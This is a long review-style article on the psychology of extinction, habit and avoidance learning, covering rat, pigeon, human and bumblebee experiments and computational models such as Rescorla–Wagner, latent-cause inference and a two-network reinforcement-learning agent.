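*Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2022) analyses the results of a standard reinstatement experiment by Samuel Gershman and colleagues. Rats heard a tone three times, each time with a shock at the end. The next day, in the extinction stage, they heard it 24 times without a shock, and they froze less and less. A day later they received two shocks with no tone. When the tone sounded again the following day, the rats froze more than they had at the end of extinction, even though it had not been paired with a shock since the first day.

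In resurgence, an old response returns because a newer one is no longer rewarded. Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues cite an experiment by Ritchey and colleagues in which people pressed an on-screen button for points worth money. They pressed it more than 100 times a minute, then stopped completely when it no longer earned points and a second button did. When the second button also stopped earning points, they went back to pressing the first, about 40 times a minute. Similarly, when a treatment replaces a harmful behaviour by rewarding a better one, the harmful one may return if the reward lapses.

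Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues tested whether this effect adds to spontaneous recovery. Eighty students shot down planes by clicking one key, then had to switch to another when the first stopped working. Half were tested immediately and half after 48 hours. In each half, the second key kept working for some students and stopped working for the rest.

Either change alone revived clicking on the first key. Students who experienced both changes clicked it 19.7 times a minute, close to the 21.6 obtained by adding the rates of the two groups that experienced only one. That sum counts any clicking that would have happened anyway twice, so the rate expected from an additive effect is somewhat lower. The test was also very short, with four trials of four seconds each, or about five clicks per student at 19.7 a minute. Resurgence did not appear on the first trial, presumably because the students had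 not yet found out that the second key had stopped working.

An extinguished response also tends to come back quickly if it is rewarded again. Rodríguez-Lausell, Goold and colleagues (2026), in *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse*, treat this rapid reacquisition, along with renewal, as a key driver of relapse to drugs. Measuring the speed of reacquisition applies the savings test to extinction, and the results need to be interpreted with the same care. Paskewitz and colleagues discuss an experiment in which extra shocks during extinction, unconnected with the old signal, slowed rats' relearning of their fear. But those rats were also slower to learn to fear a new signal, so their slow relearning doesn't prove that the old memory had weakened.

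### Why occasional reward makes a response last

A response that was rewarded only some of the time usually persists longer after rewards stop than one that was rewarded every time. This partial reinforcement effect also occurs with fear. *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development* notes that extinction is faster when a shock has followed every signal than when it has followed only some.

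The effect is hard to explain with any theory in which reward strengthens a response and failure weakens it, because a response that often failed in training should already be weaker when rewards stop. A model that uses the running estimate V, for instance, wrongly predicts that irregular reward will make the agent quit sooner.

The simplest explanation for this persistence, that irregular reward makes the change harder to notice as it does for the ideal learner, cannot be complete. In 1962 John Theios, working with rats, and Herbert Jenkins, working with pigeons, each gave animals a period of reward on every trial between the irregular reward and extinction. The end of reward should then have been as obvious to these animals as to ones that had been rewarded on every trial throughout, but they still persisted for longer.

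Two older theories can explain this by proposing that the animal has learned to persist. Abram Amsel thought that missing an expected reward is frustrating and that frustration normally disrupts the response. An animal rewarded irregularly learns that continuing while frustrated sometimes brings a reward, so frustration disrupts it less during extinction. E. J. Capaldi thought that the animal remembers its last unrewarded trial and learns that a reward can follow one. If so, the order of rewarded and unrewarded trials should matter even when their proportions are equal, and experiments have found that it does. The effect can also appear after very few training trials, which leaves little time for the learning that Amsel proposed. Neither result rules out a role for frustration after longer training.

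C. R. Gallistel and John Gibbon argued that researchers should measure persistence by counting missed rewards rather than unrewarded responses. If one press in four used to be rewarded, 40 unrewarded presses amount to only ten missed rewards. In some pigeon experiments, the birds gave up after about the same number of missed rewards, whatever proportion of trials had been rewarded before. Much of the apparent extra persistence after intermittent reward disappears when it is measured this way.

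### Extinction as partial unlearning

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule that resembles the update for V but covers several signals at once. The learner adds up the weights of all the signals present to predict the outcome, then moves each of those weights by a fraction of the prediction error. If a tone has a weight of 1 and then sounds repeatedly without a shock, its weight falls to 0. Because no association remains from which the response could recover, *The computational nature of memory modification* treats the rule as a theory in which extinction is unlearning.

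Paskewitz and colleagues reply that this conclusion depends on ignoring the surroundings. Suppose the rat goes through extinction in a new box that starts with a weight of 0. Each tone without a shock lowers the weights of the tone and the box equally, until the tone has fallen from 1 to 0.5 and the box from 0 to −0.5. The weights now add up to 0, so the rat shows no fear and stops learning, because the missing shock no longer surprises it. Half of the original association survives, but the box has become a safety signal that cancels its effect.

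If the tone now sounds in another box with a weight of 0, the prediction rises to 0.5, which produces renewal. More extinction in the original extinction box would not have prevented this, because the rat had stopped learning there. Extinction in a second, new box would reduce the tone's weight to 0.25, and extinction in a third would reduce it to 0.125. Rats do show less renewal after extinction in three settings than in one.

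The model also predicts reinstatement. With a learning rate of 0.3, two shocks without the tone raise the extinction box's value from −0.5 to 0.1, because the model treats a negative prediction as zero. If the tone sounds immediately afterwards, its value of 0.5 brings the total prediction to 0.6.

The basic rule cannot produce recovery through time alone, so Paskewitz and colleagues let negative weights shrink while positive ones stay fixed. If the box's weight shrinks by 0.2% per time step, it goes from −0.5 to about −0.07 after 1,000 steps, and the predicted danger in that box rises from 0 to 0.43. An experiment by R. W. Hendersen gives some independent support for this asymmetry. Rats were as afraid of a danger signal after 35 days as after one, but a safety signal calmed them less after the longer delay.

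The model does not easily explain some other results. If two signals are extinguished at different times and then presented in one test, the response to the one extinguished earlier recovers more. The safety value of a shared box can't explain this, since it affects both signals equally. Paskewitz and colleagues suggest that each signal might acquire some inhibition of its own. The model also predicts that ABA renewal will be only slightly stronger than AAB renewal, but the rats' lever pressing increased tenfold in ABA and 67% in AAB.

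### Extinction as a change of situation

In latent-cause models, the learner supposes that a hidden state of the world, the latent cause, produces the events it observes. It keeps separate estimates for each cause and has to work out which one is active.

Suppose a rat inferred during training that one cause produces a shock after 90% of tones, while a new cause would do so after 5%. If the rat considers the two equally likely, a single tone without a shock raises the probability of the new cause to about 90%. The rat then attributes the harmless tones to the new cause and barely changes its estimate of how often the old one produces shocks. Its fear declines because it thinks the old cause is no longer active.

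In Song and colleagues' version, a cause is more likely to be active if it was active recently. A day after extinction, the safe cause is therefore more likely to be active than the dangerous one. A month later, neither cause has been active recently, so the safe cause has almost no advantage and fear returns. A shock without the tone is evidence that the dangerous cause is active again.

The two kinds of model therefore differ in how much learning survives extinction. In the example with the box, the tone loses half its weight, whereas a latent-cause learner may lose almost nothing of what it learned.

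### Making the change gradual

If an abrupt change leads a rat to infer a new situation, a gradual change might instead lead it to revise what it learned about the old one. Gershman and colleagues tested this by comparing three kinds of extinction, each with 24 tones. In standard extinction, no tone came with a shock. In gradual extinction, shocks came with tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so they became rarer. In the reverse version, shocks came with tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so they became more frequent before stopping. No rat received a shock during the last nine tones.

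A month later, fear had returned after standard and reverse extinction but had barely changed after gradual extinction. The reinstatement test gave a similar pattern. On the day after extinction, though, the gradual group froze more than the standard group, so the method might look like a failure if tested only then.

Although latent-cause theory inspired the experiment, the original model could not reproduce the difference between the gradual and reverse versions. Song and colleagues had to add several assumptions, including that a rat settles on its most likely interpretation between sessions and forgets how uncertain it was. In the revised model, a rat infers a single cause that has become less dangerous under gradual extinction, but a dangerous cause and a safe one under the other two versions. The model still predicts too large a fall in fear after the gradual and reverse versions.

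Paskewitz and colleagues attribute the same result to attention. Early shocks keep the tone useful as a predictor, so the rat attends to it more than to the box. The box then becomes less of a safety signal, and the tone's weight falls further. In the reverse version, most shocks come too late to stop the box from becoming a safety signal. Both teams adjusted their models to fit known results, so a good match is weak evidence for either model.

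Other experiments separate the theories better. Myers and colleagues found that rats showed little or no return of fear if extinction began 10 minutes or an hour after training, but a strong return if it began a day or more later. Song and colleagues can explain this, because events close together in time seem to share a cause. In the model with decaying inhibition, the delay should make no difference, since the rat has no inhibition to lose before extinction begins. But latent-cause models have trouble explaining blocking, in which an animal learns little about a new signal if another signal already predicts the outcome. The Rescorla–Wagner rule explains this easily, because there is no prediction error left to learn from.

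The evidence on gradual extinction is mixed. In people, it reduced the return of fear as measured by startle, but not as measured by sweating or by how much they said they expected a shock. Rescorla had found that gradual extinction protected less against reinstatement than standard extinction did. Song and colleagues point out that the reminder shocks in that experiment were very weak, at 0.5 milliamps compared with 3 in related experiments, and may not have worked as reminders.

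### How much of the old learning survives

When a response returns after extinction, it shows that some of the learning survived, but the rate of responding is a poor measure of how much. In the first experiment by Benavides and colleagues, the rats resumed pressing the lever at 5% to 25% of their training rate. They may have lost most of the habit, or they may have kept it but pressed less because the lever had recently stopped producing rewards. Testing without rewards also lowers the rate further, because the test is itself a new round of extinction.

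In *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of pavlovian and instrumental extinction learning*, Bouton, Maren and McNally (2020) likewise conclude that extinction depends little on erasing the original learning. Special procedures may erase more of it. For example, playing the tone once between 10 minutes and an hour before extinction has reduced later fear in both rats and people, though other laboratories have not always reproduced this. On the latent-cause account, the reminder and the pause lead the learner to infer that the old situation is back, so the learner revises the old memory when harmless tones follow.

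A learned response that recovers in one test may not recover in another. *Sex-dependent effects of chronic exercise on cognitive flexibility but not hippocampal Bdnf* cites experiments in which damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, abolished renewal but not reinstatement. Damage to the fornix, a bundle of nerve fibres connected to the hippocampus, abolished reinstatement but not renewal or spontaneous recovery.

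The habits and fears in these experiments were also newly learned. The rats had pressed for a few weeks at most, the students had shot down 12 planes before the first key failed, and the frightened rats had received three shocks. The results may not apply to someone who has smoked for twenty years. Most of the subjects were rats, pigeons or university students, and the experimenter chose the reward and when to remove it, usually removing it completely. Outside the laboratory, rewards often dwindle or come and go, which is closer to the irregular training that makes responses last.

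Bouton and colleagues point out that relapse is also worse outside the laboratory because the old behavior is rewarded again. A smoker who lapses in a familiar bar gets nicotine, while a rat that returns to its old box and presses the lever gets nothing and soon stops again.

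## Experiments that make a learned reward worthless

Devaluation experiments make a reward unappealing instead of withholding it. If a rat keeps pressing a lever for pellets it no longer wants, researchers usually conclude that pressing has become a habit. That conclusion can be wrong, because rats and people sometimes keep working for a devalued reward for other reasons.

### Spoiling the reward and checking that it worked

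Experimenters usually make a food reward worthless to an animal by making the animal ill after it eats the food or by letting it eat its fill. Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, used the second method. Rats had an hour of free access to either the food they had earned by pressing a lever or ordinary lab chow, then a three-minute test with the lever but no food. Because the rats could fill up in both conditions, the comparison separates the effect of tiring of one food from a general loss of appetite.

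*Conditioned taste aversion versus avoidance* describes work by Bernard Balleine and colleagues on rats that had become ill after eating a food. Rats that tasted the food again before a later test pressed far less for it, but rats that had not tasted it again pressed vigorously. Balleine's explanation is that a rat has to taste the food to discover that it has become disgusting. Reduced hunger works in a similar way. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found that rats that were less hungry than during training pressed no less, unless they had previously eaten the pellets when less hungry. A rat without this experience may be pressing deliberately to get food, using out-of-date information about its value.

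The rats receive no pellets during the final test, so any early difference between the devalued group and its controls must come from what the rats already knew. The test has to be short because extinction soon reduces pressing in every group.

Many experimenters follow the unrewarded test with a rewarded one to check that the aversion was real. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats that had received amphetamine pressed a lever for a devalued food as much as controls did when no food was delivered. Once food was delivered again, the devalued rats pressed less than controls. In the unrewarded test, rats with the aversion visited the food tray at 39% of their earlier rate, compared with 109% for rats without it. The amphetamine rats showed this drop too, so they had learned that the food was bad but did not apply this to lever pressing.

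### What long training does to rats

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the devaluation test in the early 1980s. After moderate training, their rats pressed a lever less for a food they had come to dislike. This is evidence against Thorndike's view that an animal learns only a connection between a situation and a response. But Adams found that rats with much more training kept pressing for the devalued food. In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) credit Adams with the discovery and describe a long series of replications. These results led to the standard account, in which an action starts out goal-directed and repetition turns it into a habit.

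Some later experiments support this account. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training*, mice with extended training kept pressing a lever for a devalued reward. But their licking and their visits to check for food stayed sensitive to the reward's value, so extended training had not made them inflexible in general.

Other experiments have not found the change. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla reported in 1985 that rats' responses could stay sensitive to devaluation after extensive training. *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity* (2019) compared rats that had practised a sequence of actions for 20 or 60 days. Both groups were equally goal-directed on an overall measure of performance, though devaluation had different effects on how quickly they started and finished the sequence.

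In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, 44 rats pressed a lever for alcohol. Free access to alcohol before a test clearly reduced their pressing, both after 50 training sessions and after at least 100. The size of the reduction did not differ reliably between the two tests, though it grew in some rats and shrank in others.

Iguchi and colleagues tested separate groups of 10 or 11 rats after 2, 8 and 16 days of training, then gave the last group 15 more days and tested it again. Devaluation affected pressing in the middle of training, but not at the beginning or in the late stage. The late insensitivity fits the standard account, but long practice can't explain the insensitivity at 2 days. With groups this small, a real effect of devaluation could also go undetected.

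The reward schedule may explain part of the disagreement. The rats working for alcohol were on a ratio schedule, where each press has the same chance of producing a reward, so pressing twice as fast brings about twice as many rewards. Iguchi's rats were on an interval schedule, where a reward becomes available after a delay averaging 60 seconds and pressing faster barely helps. An animal on a ratio schedule constantly gets evidence that its pressing affects how much reward it receives, which could keep the action goal-directed. The difference in schedules doesn't explain the result at 2 days, and long training alone doesn't reliably produce a habit.

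### An aversion learned somewhere else

Experimenters often make the rat ill in its home cage and test it in the lever box. This would be a problem if the rat's aversion to the pellets were limited to the cage, because it would still want them in the box. Bouton, Allan and colleagues (2021) checked for this in *Effect of context on the instrumental reinforcer devaluation effect* and found a more awkward result.

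Rats pressed less in the test if they had acquired the aversion in the lever box, but not if they had acquired it in the home cage, even if they later encountered the pellets in the lever box. A second lever-style box, matched for familiarity and for the way pellets arrived, gave the same result as the home cage. But the rats refused pellets offered in the test box, so the aversion had transferred even though it had not reduced their pressing.

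By the usual definition, this continued pressing is a habit. Yet rats with the same lever training stopped pressing if the illness had happened in the lever box, so the training had not made pressing independent of its outcome. Bouton and colleagues suggest that during training rats learn that the reward belongs to a particular place. Offering the food in the test room as a check therefore doesn't settle whether pressing is a habit.

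Satiety can produce the same mismatch. In *A time course analysis of satiety-induced instrumental outcome devaluation*, rats learned two responses for two foods, then ate one of the foods freely for an hour in separate cages. When tested immediately or two hours later, they ate less of that food and worked less for it. After five hours, they still ate less of it but no longer worked less for it. When they had eaten freely in the lever box instead, they worked less for that food even after five hours.

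Comparing groups given short and long training is safer than drawing a conclusion from a single group, because the reward can be devalued in the same place for both. The comparison would still mislead if longer training strengthened the association between the reward and the place.

### Five failures in people

A 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues was for years the main evidence that long training produces habits in people. Its 31 participants trained for either one day or three, pressing keys for two snack foods when abstract pictures appeared on a screen. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. In the test, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing.

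In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), De Wit, Kindt and colleagues reported five attempts between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits by overtraining. Two closely followed Tricomi's experiment. One used a "slips-of-action" task, in which people must respond quickly to some pictures but hold back for others whose rewards have lost their value. The other two trained people to avoid an electric shock or a loud noise.

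The shock experiment involved 74 Cambridge students. A square on the left or right of a screen signaled a shock to that wrist, which the student could prevent by pressing the matching foot pedal within three quarters of a second. One group had two training trials with each signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the student, and gave nine test trials without shocks. If practice had created a habit, the group with more training should have pressed more for the disconnected wrist. It did not, and none of the other four experiments found stronger habits after longer training.

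Tricomi's experiment had an effect size of 0.78. De Wit and colleagues aimed for at least 24 people per group, enough for about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.40. If the true effect were 0.40 in all five tasks, the chance of missing it every time would be about 1 in 3,000. They could still have missed a much smaller effect, or a habit that their tests could not detect.

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder tend to do worse on such tests, which some researchers have taken as a sign of strong habits. De Wit and colleagues suggest that if practice doesn't affect the results, the poor scores may instead reflect weak goal-directed control.

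### People who still want the reward

Later studies by Pool and colleagues and by Gera and colleagues also found that longer training on Tricomi's task had no effect. But most participants in both training groups hardly changed how they responded after devaluation. Both teams concluded that the task produced habits within a day, leaving little room for further training to strengthen them.

In July 2026, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues proposed that many of these people still wanted the food. They did not have to eat what they won during the test, and a person who is full now may want a snack later. The researchers describe an earlier study in which smokers kept responding for tobacco after smoking as much as they wanted, knowing that the craving would return.

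Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money to devalue the reward more thoroughly. Participants pressed keys to collect pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each of which added to their pay. After training, they learned from a message that collecting one of the two would now reduce their pay. Of the 107 students in the analysis, 55 had trained for two blocks on one day and 52 for twelve blocks over three days.

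Both groups pressed much less for the item that now cost money, by more than two standard deviations (*d* = 2.07 after short training and 2.39 after long). Training length made no significant difference to this effect (partial η² = 0.02), and the experiment had a 90% chance of detecting an interaction with a partial η² of 0.055. A Bayesian analysis favoured no interaction by only 1.6 to 1, so a small effect of training length remains possible.

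The researchers also sorted participants into clusters by how much their responding had changed. The more responsive cluster contained 56% of the short-training group and 77% of the long-training group, the opposite of what habit formation predicts. Even the less responsive cluster adjusted about as much, on average, as the "sensitive" participants in the earlier studies. Some people in this cluster never pressed for the devalued item during the test, but they had pressed so little during training that their scores could hardly change.

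People who rated the devalued item as less unpleasant tended to change their behaviour less (ρ = 0.32). Reanalysis of the two earlier datasets found a similar pattern: responding tended to fall more when devaluation had made a snack less appealing, with correlations of 0.20 in Pool's data and 0.28 in Gera's. Changes in hunger did not predict responding in either dataset. These correlations are modest, and the researchers had not planned the analyses in advance. They show that weak devaluation contributed to the apparent habits, but they probably do not show that it explains all of them. The experiment had no group that received the original snack treatment, so other differences between money and food could have affected the results.

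### Habits under time pressure

People might form habits in these tasks but suppress them when they have time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned which of four responses went with each of four pictures, in one session or over four days. The researchers then changed the correct responses for two of the pictures. The four-day group gave the old response by mistake more often, but only when they had to answer very quickly. In other work, people with longer training were slower to give the correct new response.

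Time pressure has not always revealed an effect of practice. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, Watson, Gladwin and colleagues (2022) designed a game in which vans and scooters carried four kinds of ice cream. At the start of each training block, players saw which two kinds would earn points and which two would lose them. When a vehicle passed, they had 600 milliseconds to press a key if it carried a kind that earned points. The correct response to each vehicle stayed the same throughout training, so players could form a habit of pressing for some vehicles and ignoring others.

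In the test, some ice creams kept their training value and others changed. When players had to hold back, they made more errors with vehicles they used to press for than with vehicles they had never pressed for. They also did worse when they had to press for a vehicle they used to ignore. A test that only removes value would not detect this second effect, a learned tendency to do nothing.

The 28 players analyzed in the first experiment saw some vehicles three times as often as others. They rated their responses to the frequent vehicles as more automatic, but they were no worse at changing those responses. In a second experiment with extended training, people who rated their responses as more automatic made more slips. Watson and colleagues therefore found signs of habits but not the expected effect of repetition. These simple habits may form almost completely within the shorter training,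 or some of the errors may come from having to work out a new value in a fraction of a second.

### A model that learns to copy itself

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, built an agent from two neural networks. The control network chooses every action. The default network learns to predict the control network's choices, and a penalty on complexity keeps its predictions simple. The agent maximises

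expected reward − α × KL(control, default) − β × complexity of default

where KL measures how far the control policy departs from the default, and α and β set the two penalties. The researchers limit the default network's complexity by adding noise to its weights, which makes precise settings hard to maintain. A simple default helps the agent learn related tasks faster, because it keeps what its past behaviour had in common.

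The default network comes to act like a store of habits. In one simulation, a cue told the agent which of two corners to go to, and one corner was the goal in 90% of episodes. The complete agent followed the cue. When the researchers disabled the control network, the agent always went to the corner that was more often the goal, whatever the cue.

In the overtraining experiment, the agent could either press a lever, which gave a reward of 1 half the time, or take "leisure", which always gave 0.1. This stage lasted between 100 and 2,000 trials. Pressing then earned nothing for 750 trials. In the omission version, leisure gave 0.1 on half of these trials and 1.1 on the other half, so the agent could earn the large reward only by not pressing. In another version, leisure still gave 0.1, so the old reward stopped. The researchers measured how likely the agent was to press at the end.

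Agents that had trained for longer were slower to stop pressing the lever, and removing the default network reduced this effect. Some slowing should remain without that network, because a policy gradient agent alone also takes longer to reverse its behavior after longer training.

The KL penalty keeps the control policy close to the default. For any given default, the best policy's log-odds of pressing are the default's log-odds plus d/α, where d is the advantage of pressing over leisure. The simulation set α to 0.1, and d is 0.4 during training, which raises the log-odds by 4. If the default starts at even odds, the best policy presses 98% of the time. The default then moves towards that figure, which lets the control policy press even more often.

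In the omission stage, d is −0.6, which lowers the log-odds by 6. The best policy now presses only 2% of the time if the default presses 90% of the time, but it still presses 71% of the time if long training has raised the default to 99.9%. When the reward merely stops, d is only −0.1, and the best policy presses 77% and 99.7% of the time for the same two defaults. The control network can therefore respond fully only as the default changes, and the default changes only by copying the control network.

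Moskovitz and colleagues compared the general pattern with animal results but did not fit the model to individual animals or simulate devaluation. In this task, the rewards the agent collects are the networks' only information about what a pellet is worth. Spoiling the pellets beforehand would therefore not change pressing in an unrewarded test, even after very short training. Moderately trained rats do press less in such a test, so the model would need some way to represent the outcome itself to reproduce their behavior.

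### Stored values or repetition

Model-free reinforcement learning treats a habit as a stored action value, which rises with reward and falls when the outcome is worse than expected. On the alternative view, a habit is a tendency that grows each time the animal takes the action, whatever follows, much as in Thorndike's law of exercise. The default network is close to this second view because it learns from the agent's own behaviour and only indirectly from reward. However, it copies the probabilities of all the actions, not just the one taken.

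The stored-value and repetition views both predict that a habit will survive devaluation, so the standard test can't decide between them. The effect of overtraining once seemed to favour the repetition view, because a stored value soon reaches its limit, while a slowly growing tendency to repeat an action could keep strengthening. To explain the effect, a stored-value theory needs an extra assumption, such as Daw's proposal that the brain relies more on the stored value with practice. But the overtraining effect is so unreliable that it is weak evidence for either view.

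Better evidence for repetition comes from tasks in which rats choose between two options whose chances of reward drift over time. The rats tend to repeat earlier choices whether or not those choices were rewarded. The two-network agent did the same, but a version without the default network did not. Moskovitz and colleagues also cite evidence that dopamine in one part of the striatum, a brain region involved in habits, signals how unexpected an action was rather than how unexpected a reward was. An animal would need that kind of signal to learn from repetition alone.

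Repetition can't be the whole explanation, since rats eventually stop pressing a lever that no longer delivers a reward. Some process sensitive to reward has to oppose it, as the control network does in the model. Repetition and a reward-sensitive process together are more plausible than either alone, but they don't easily explain why mice kept pressing for a devalued reward while licking and checking for it less. The mice had practised all three responses, and none of the stored values would have changed until they tasted the reward again.

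Perhaps licking and checking weaken as soon as food loses its appeal because they are direct reactions to signs of food. But such reactions may also become inflexible. In *Habits in Pavlovian learning*, González and de Brugada (2026) studied responses to signals that predict food regardless of what the learner does. Satiety reduced responding after brief training, but responding continued after extended training.

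## Experiments that remove the danger behind an avoidance response

In 1953 the psychologists Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne published *Traumatic Avoidance Learning*, a study of dogs in a box divided into two compartments by a barrier. A trial began when the light over the dog's compartment went out and a gate above the barrier rose. Ten seconds later the floor delivered a severe shock, unless the dog had already jumped to the other side. Once the dogs were jumping reliably, the researchers switched off the shock permanently. After 200 trials without a shock, the dogs were still jumping, and they tended to jump sooner after the signal than before.

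The researchers had more success when they blocked the jump with a sheet of glass, so that the dog had to stay through the signal and found that no shock followed. Vervliet and Indekeu (2015) report in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* that seven of nine dogs stopped jumping once the glass was removed.

Punishing an avoidance response is a less reliable remedy. Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, notes that if the punishment is the same unpleasant event that taught the response, it usually strengthens the response at first and only sometimes weakens it later. He describes an experiment in which Carlsmith trained some rats to run from a shock and others to run from a loud horn, then punished them for running. The rats stopped running sooner when the punishment differed from the event they had learned to avoid. Solomon found this puzzling, but a rat shocked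 for running has new evidence that the place is dangerous, and it has learned to run from that danger.

### Fear, relief and the calm dog

The dogs' behaviour was a problem for the two-factor theory of the American psychologist Orval Mowrer, then a popular explanation of avoidance. Mowrer wanted to know what rewards the jump, because behaviourists were unwilling to explain it by a shock that had not happened. In *Avoidance learning*, Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015) describe his solution. First, the signal comes to cause fear because shocks have followed it. Then the dog jumps, which ends the signal or takes the dog away from it. The drop in fear rewards the jump, and avoiding the shock is only a by-product. Russell's burnt child, who feels relief on backing away from the fireplace, learns in much the same way.

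On this theory, avoidance should fade when fear does. A signal that comes 200 times without a shock should stop frightening the dog, and jumping should then bring no relief. Solomon's well-trained dogs looked calm but kept jumping.

Solomon and Wynne argued in 1954 that the dogs' fear had survived because they jumped so fast. A dog that leaves within a second or two is barely exposed to the signal, so its fear has little chance to extinguish. If the dog is slow one day, its fear builds up, and the relief it feels after jumping makes the next jump quick again.

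Vervliet and Indekeu's experiments on people fit this reply. In the first, twenty participants, mostly psychology students, learned that a blue lamp on a screen meant a shock to the arm and a yellow lamp meant none. They could cancel the shock by clicking a red button. Over eight trials with the button, they rated the blue lamp as less and less dangerous. When the button disappeared, their ratings jumped back to about the original level. They had felt safe because they could click, but they still believed the blue lamp meant a shock.

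Other objections to the theory are harder to answer. Rats can learn to avoid shocks that arrive at regular intervals without any signal. Defenders reply that the passage of time, or the feel of the rat's own movements, acts as a signal. They may be right, but the theory is hard to test if they can assume an unobserved signal whenever the experiment doesn't provide one.

Exposure therapy brings people into contact with what they fear. The theory also implies that a patient who leaves while still frightened should feel a burst of relief that strengthens the urge to leave. Yet in studies that Krypotos and colleagues cite, patients improved about as much whether they stopped while their fear was high or after it had fallen.

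### How jumping hides the change

Later theories put more weight on the animal's expectations that it will be shocked if it stays and won't be if it jumps. Each jump confirms the second expectation but doesn't test the first.

Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues (2018), in *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies*, describe a simulation of this process. Each trial runs from State 1, when a light comes on, to State 6, when the shock arrives. At first, a model-free agent cannot escape, and the negative value of the shock spreads back from State 6 to State 1. The agent can then jump to safety at a small cost, and it soon learns to do so from State 1. State 1 becomes less aversive because it now leads to safety, but States 2 to 6 stay aversive because the agent rarely visits them. A dog with values like these would look calm when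 the light came on and become frightened if it had to stay.

In the simulation, avoidance eventually ends without outside help. The agent occasionally jumps late, for example from State 3, and nothing bad happens. State 3 then becomes less aversive, so the agent jumps late more often. Its jumps come later and later until they stop.

Rodents show the same pattern. Experimenters first gave the animals inescapable shocks about ten seconds after a light, then provided a way out and stopped the shocks at the same time. Over the next 20 trials, the rodents fled faster and faster. They kept fleeing for many more trials before they slowed down, and after 270 trials they were staying past the time when the shock used to come. Solomon's 200 trials may therefore have been too few for his dogs to stop, though they had also been trained with a very severe shock.

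Suppose a softmax agent with a temperature of 1 values staying at −10 and jumping at −0.1. Staying is now harmless, but the agent stays on only about one trial in 20,000, so it has little chance to learn this. If someone blocks the jump for 20 trials, then with a learning rate of 0.1 the value of staying rises to about −1.2. The agent still prefers to jump, but it now stays on about one trial in four, which is often enough to learn the rest by itself. Moutoussis and colleagues report the same pattern in their simulation, where blocking the response only had to remove enough of the aversive value for the agent to start learning from its own choices.

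They also use the rules of probability to show why imperfect avoidance only delays correcting a false belief, as it did for Denrell's learners. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a once vicious dog is now harmless, and that otherwise it bites on 80% of visits. After one visit without a bite, you should put the chance that it is harmless at about 36%, and after two at about 74%. If a vicious dog would bite on only 5% of visits, one visit without a bite should still raise your estimate, but only slightly.

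Anxious people often don't seem to learn like this, and their avoidance can even grow while nothing bad happens. Moutoussis and colleagues suggest that some people treat a harmless outcome as a near miss. Someone who feels anxious in a café and leaves unharmed may conclude that something terrible almost happened, so the visit makes the café seem more dangerous. This hypothesis would explain why experience fails to help. They propose experiments to test it but have not yet tested it directly.

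### Meeting the change and avoiding anyway

Avoidance can last for reasons other than a lack of contact with the changed conditions. In *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability for PTSD*, Allen, Myers and colleagues (2019) compare two kinds of rat that learned to prevent a shock by pressing a lever during a warning signal. Even after long training, Sprague Dawley rats, a common laboratory stock, usually fail to press on the first trial of a session and get a shock before they start avoiding again. Some researchers think these rats are checking whether the old rules still apply. Whatever the reason, a rat that skips the first press soon finds out when the shock has been removed.

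Wistar Kyoto rats, an unusually timid inbred strain, press from the first trial and on nearly every trial after it, so at first they have almost no chance to notice that the shock has stopped. They press less by the end of an extinction session, which means they have sat through the signal unharmed, but they press again on the first trial of the next session. Housing the rats in pairs to reduce their anxiety speeds up the decline within each session but does not prevent this return. The return looks like spontaneous recovery, and more exposure to the harmless signal during the session would not necessarily stop it.

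Strong avoidance does not always extinguish slowly. Allen and colleagues describe a computer game in which players could hide a spaceship from bombs. People with severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder hid more than others while there were bombs to avoid. After the bombs stopped, the decline in hiding did not differ between the two groups.

The kind of harm may also matter. Sarlak, Ashouri and colleagues (2026), in *Aversive memory and extinction learning for noxious stimuli and aversive tastants*, trained 40 bumblebees on blue and yellow artificial flowers. One colour always offered sugar water. The other gave half the bees sugar water with a 20-volt shock and the rest a saturated salt solution. Both groups learned at a similar speed over ten foraging trips, and their choices were more than 90% correct after six. The researchers then switched off the shocks, filled every flower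 with plain water, and tested the bees 1, 3, 5, 7 and 14 days after training.

Avoidance faded about three times faster in bees that had tasted salt than in bees that had been shocked (fitted rates of 0.0861 and 0.0264). Over all the tests, the median bee in the salt group made seven visits to the formerly bad flowers, compared with two in the shock group. Staying away gave the shock group fewer chances to learn, but that didn't fully explain the difference. Even after landing on a formerly bad flower without harm, bees in the shock group had an average 9% probability of choosing such flowers again, compared with 21% in the salt group.

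Sarlak and colleagues suggest that shock and salt may produce different kinds of memory. They argue that if the shock had simply been the stronger punishment, bees would have learned to avoid it faster. But the shock group made fewer visits to the bad flowers during training, with a median of 9 compared with 13.5 for the salt group, so a difference in strength is still a good possible explanation.

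In the tests, the good flowers also lost their sugar when the bad ones became harmless, so a bee that switched colours may have been giving up on the old source of sugar as well as losing its aversion. This applied to both groups, so it doesn't by itself explain the difference between them, but the rates are hard to treat as measures of fading aversion alone. Some bees also seemed to avoid the bad colour again at the start of later tests, though the data were too sparse to analyse statistically.

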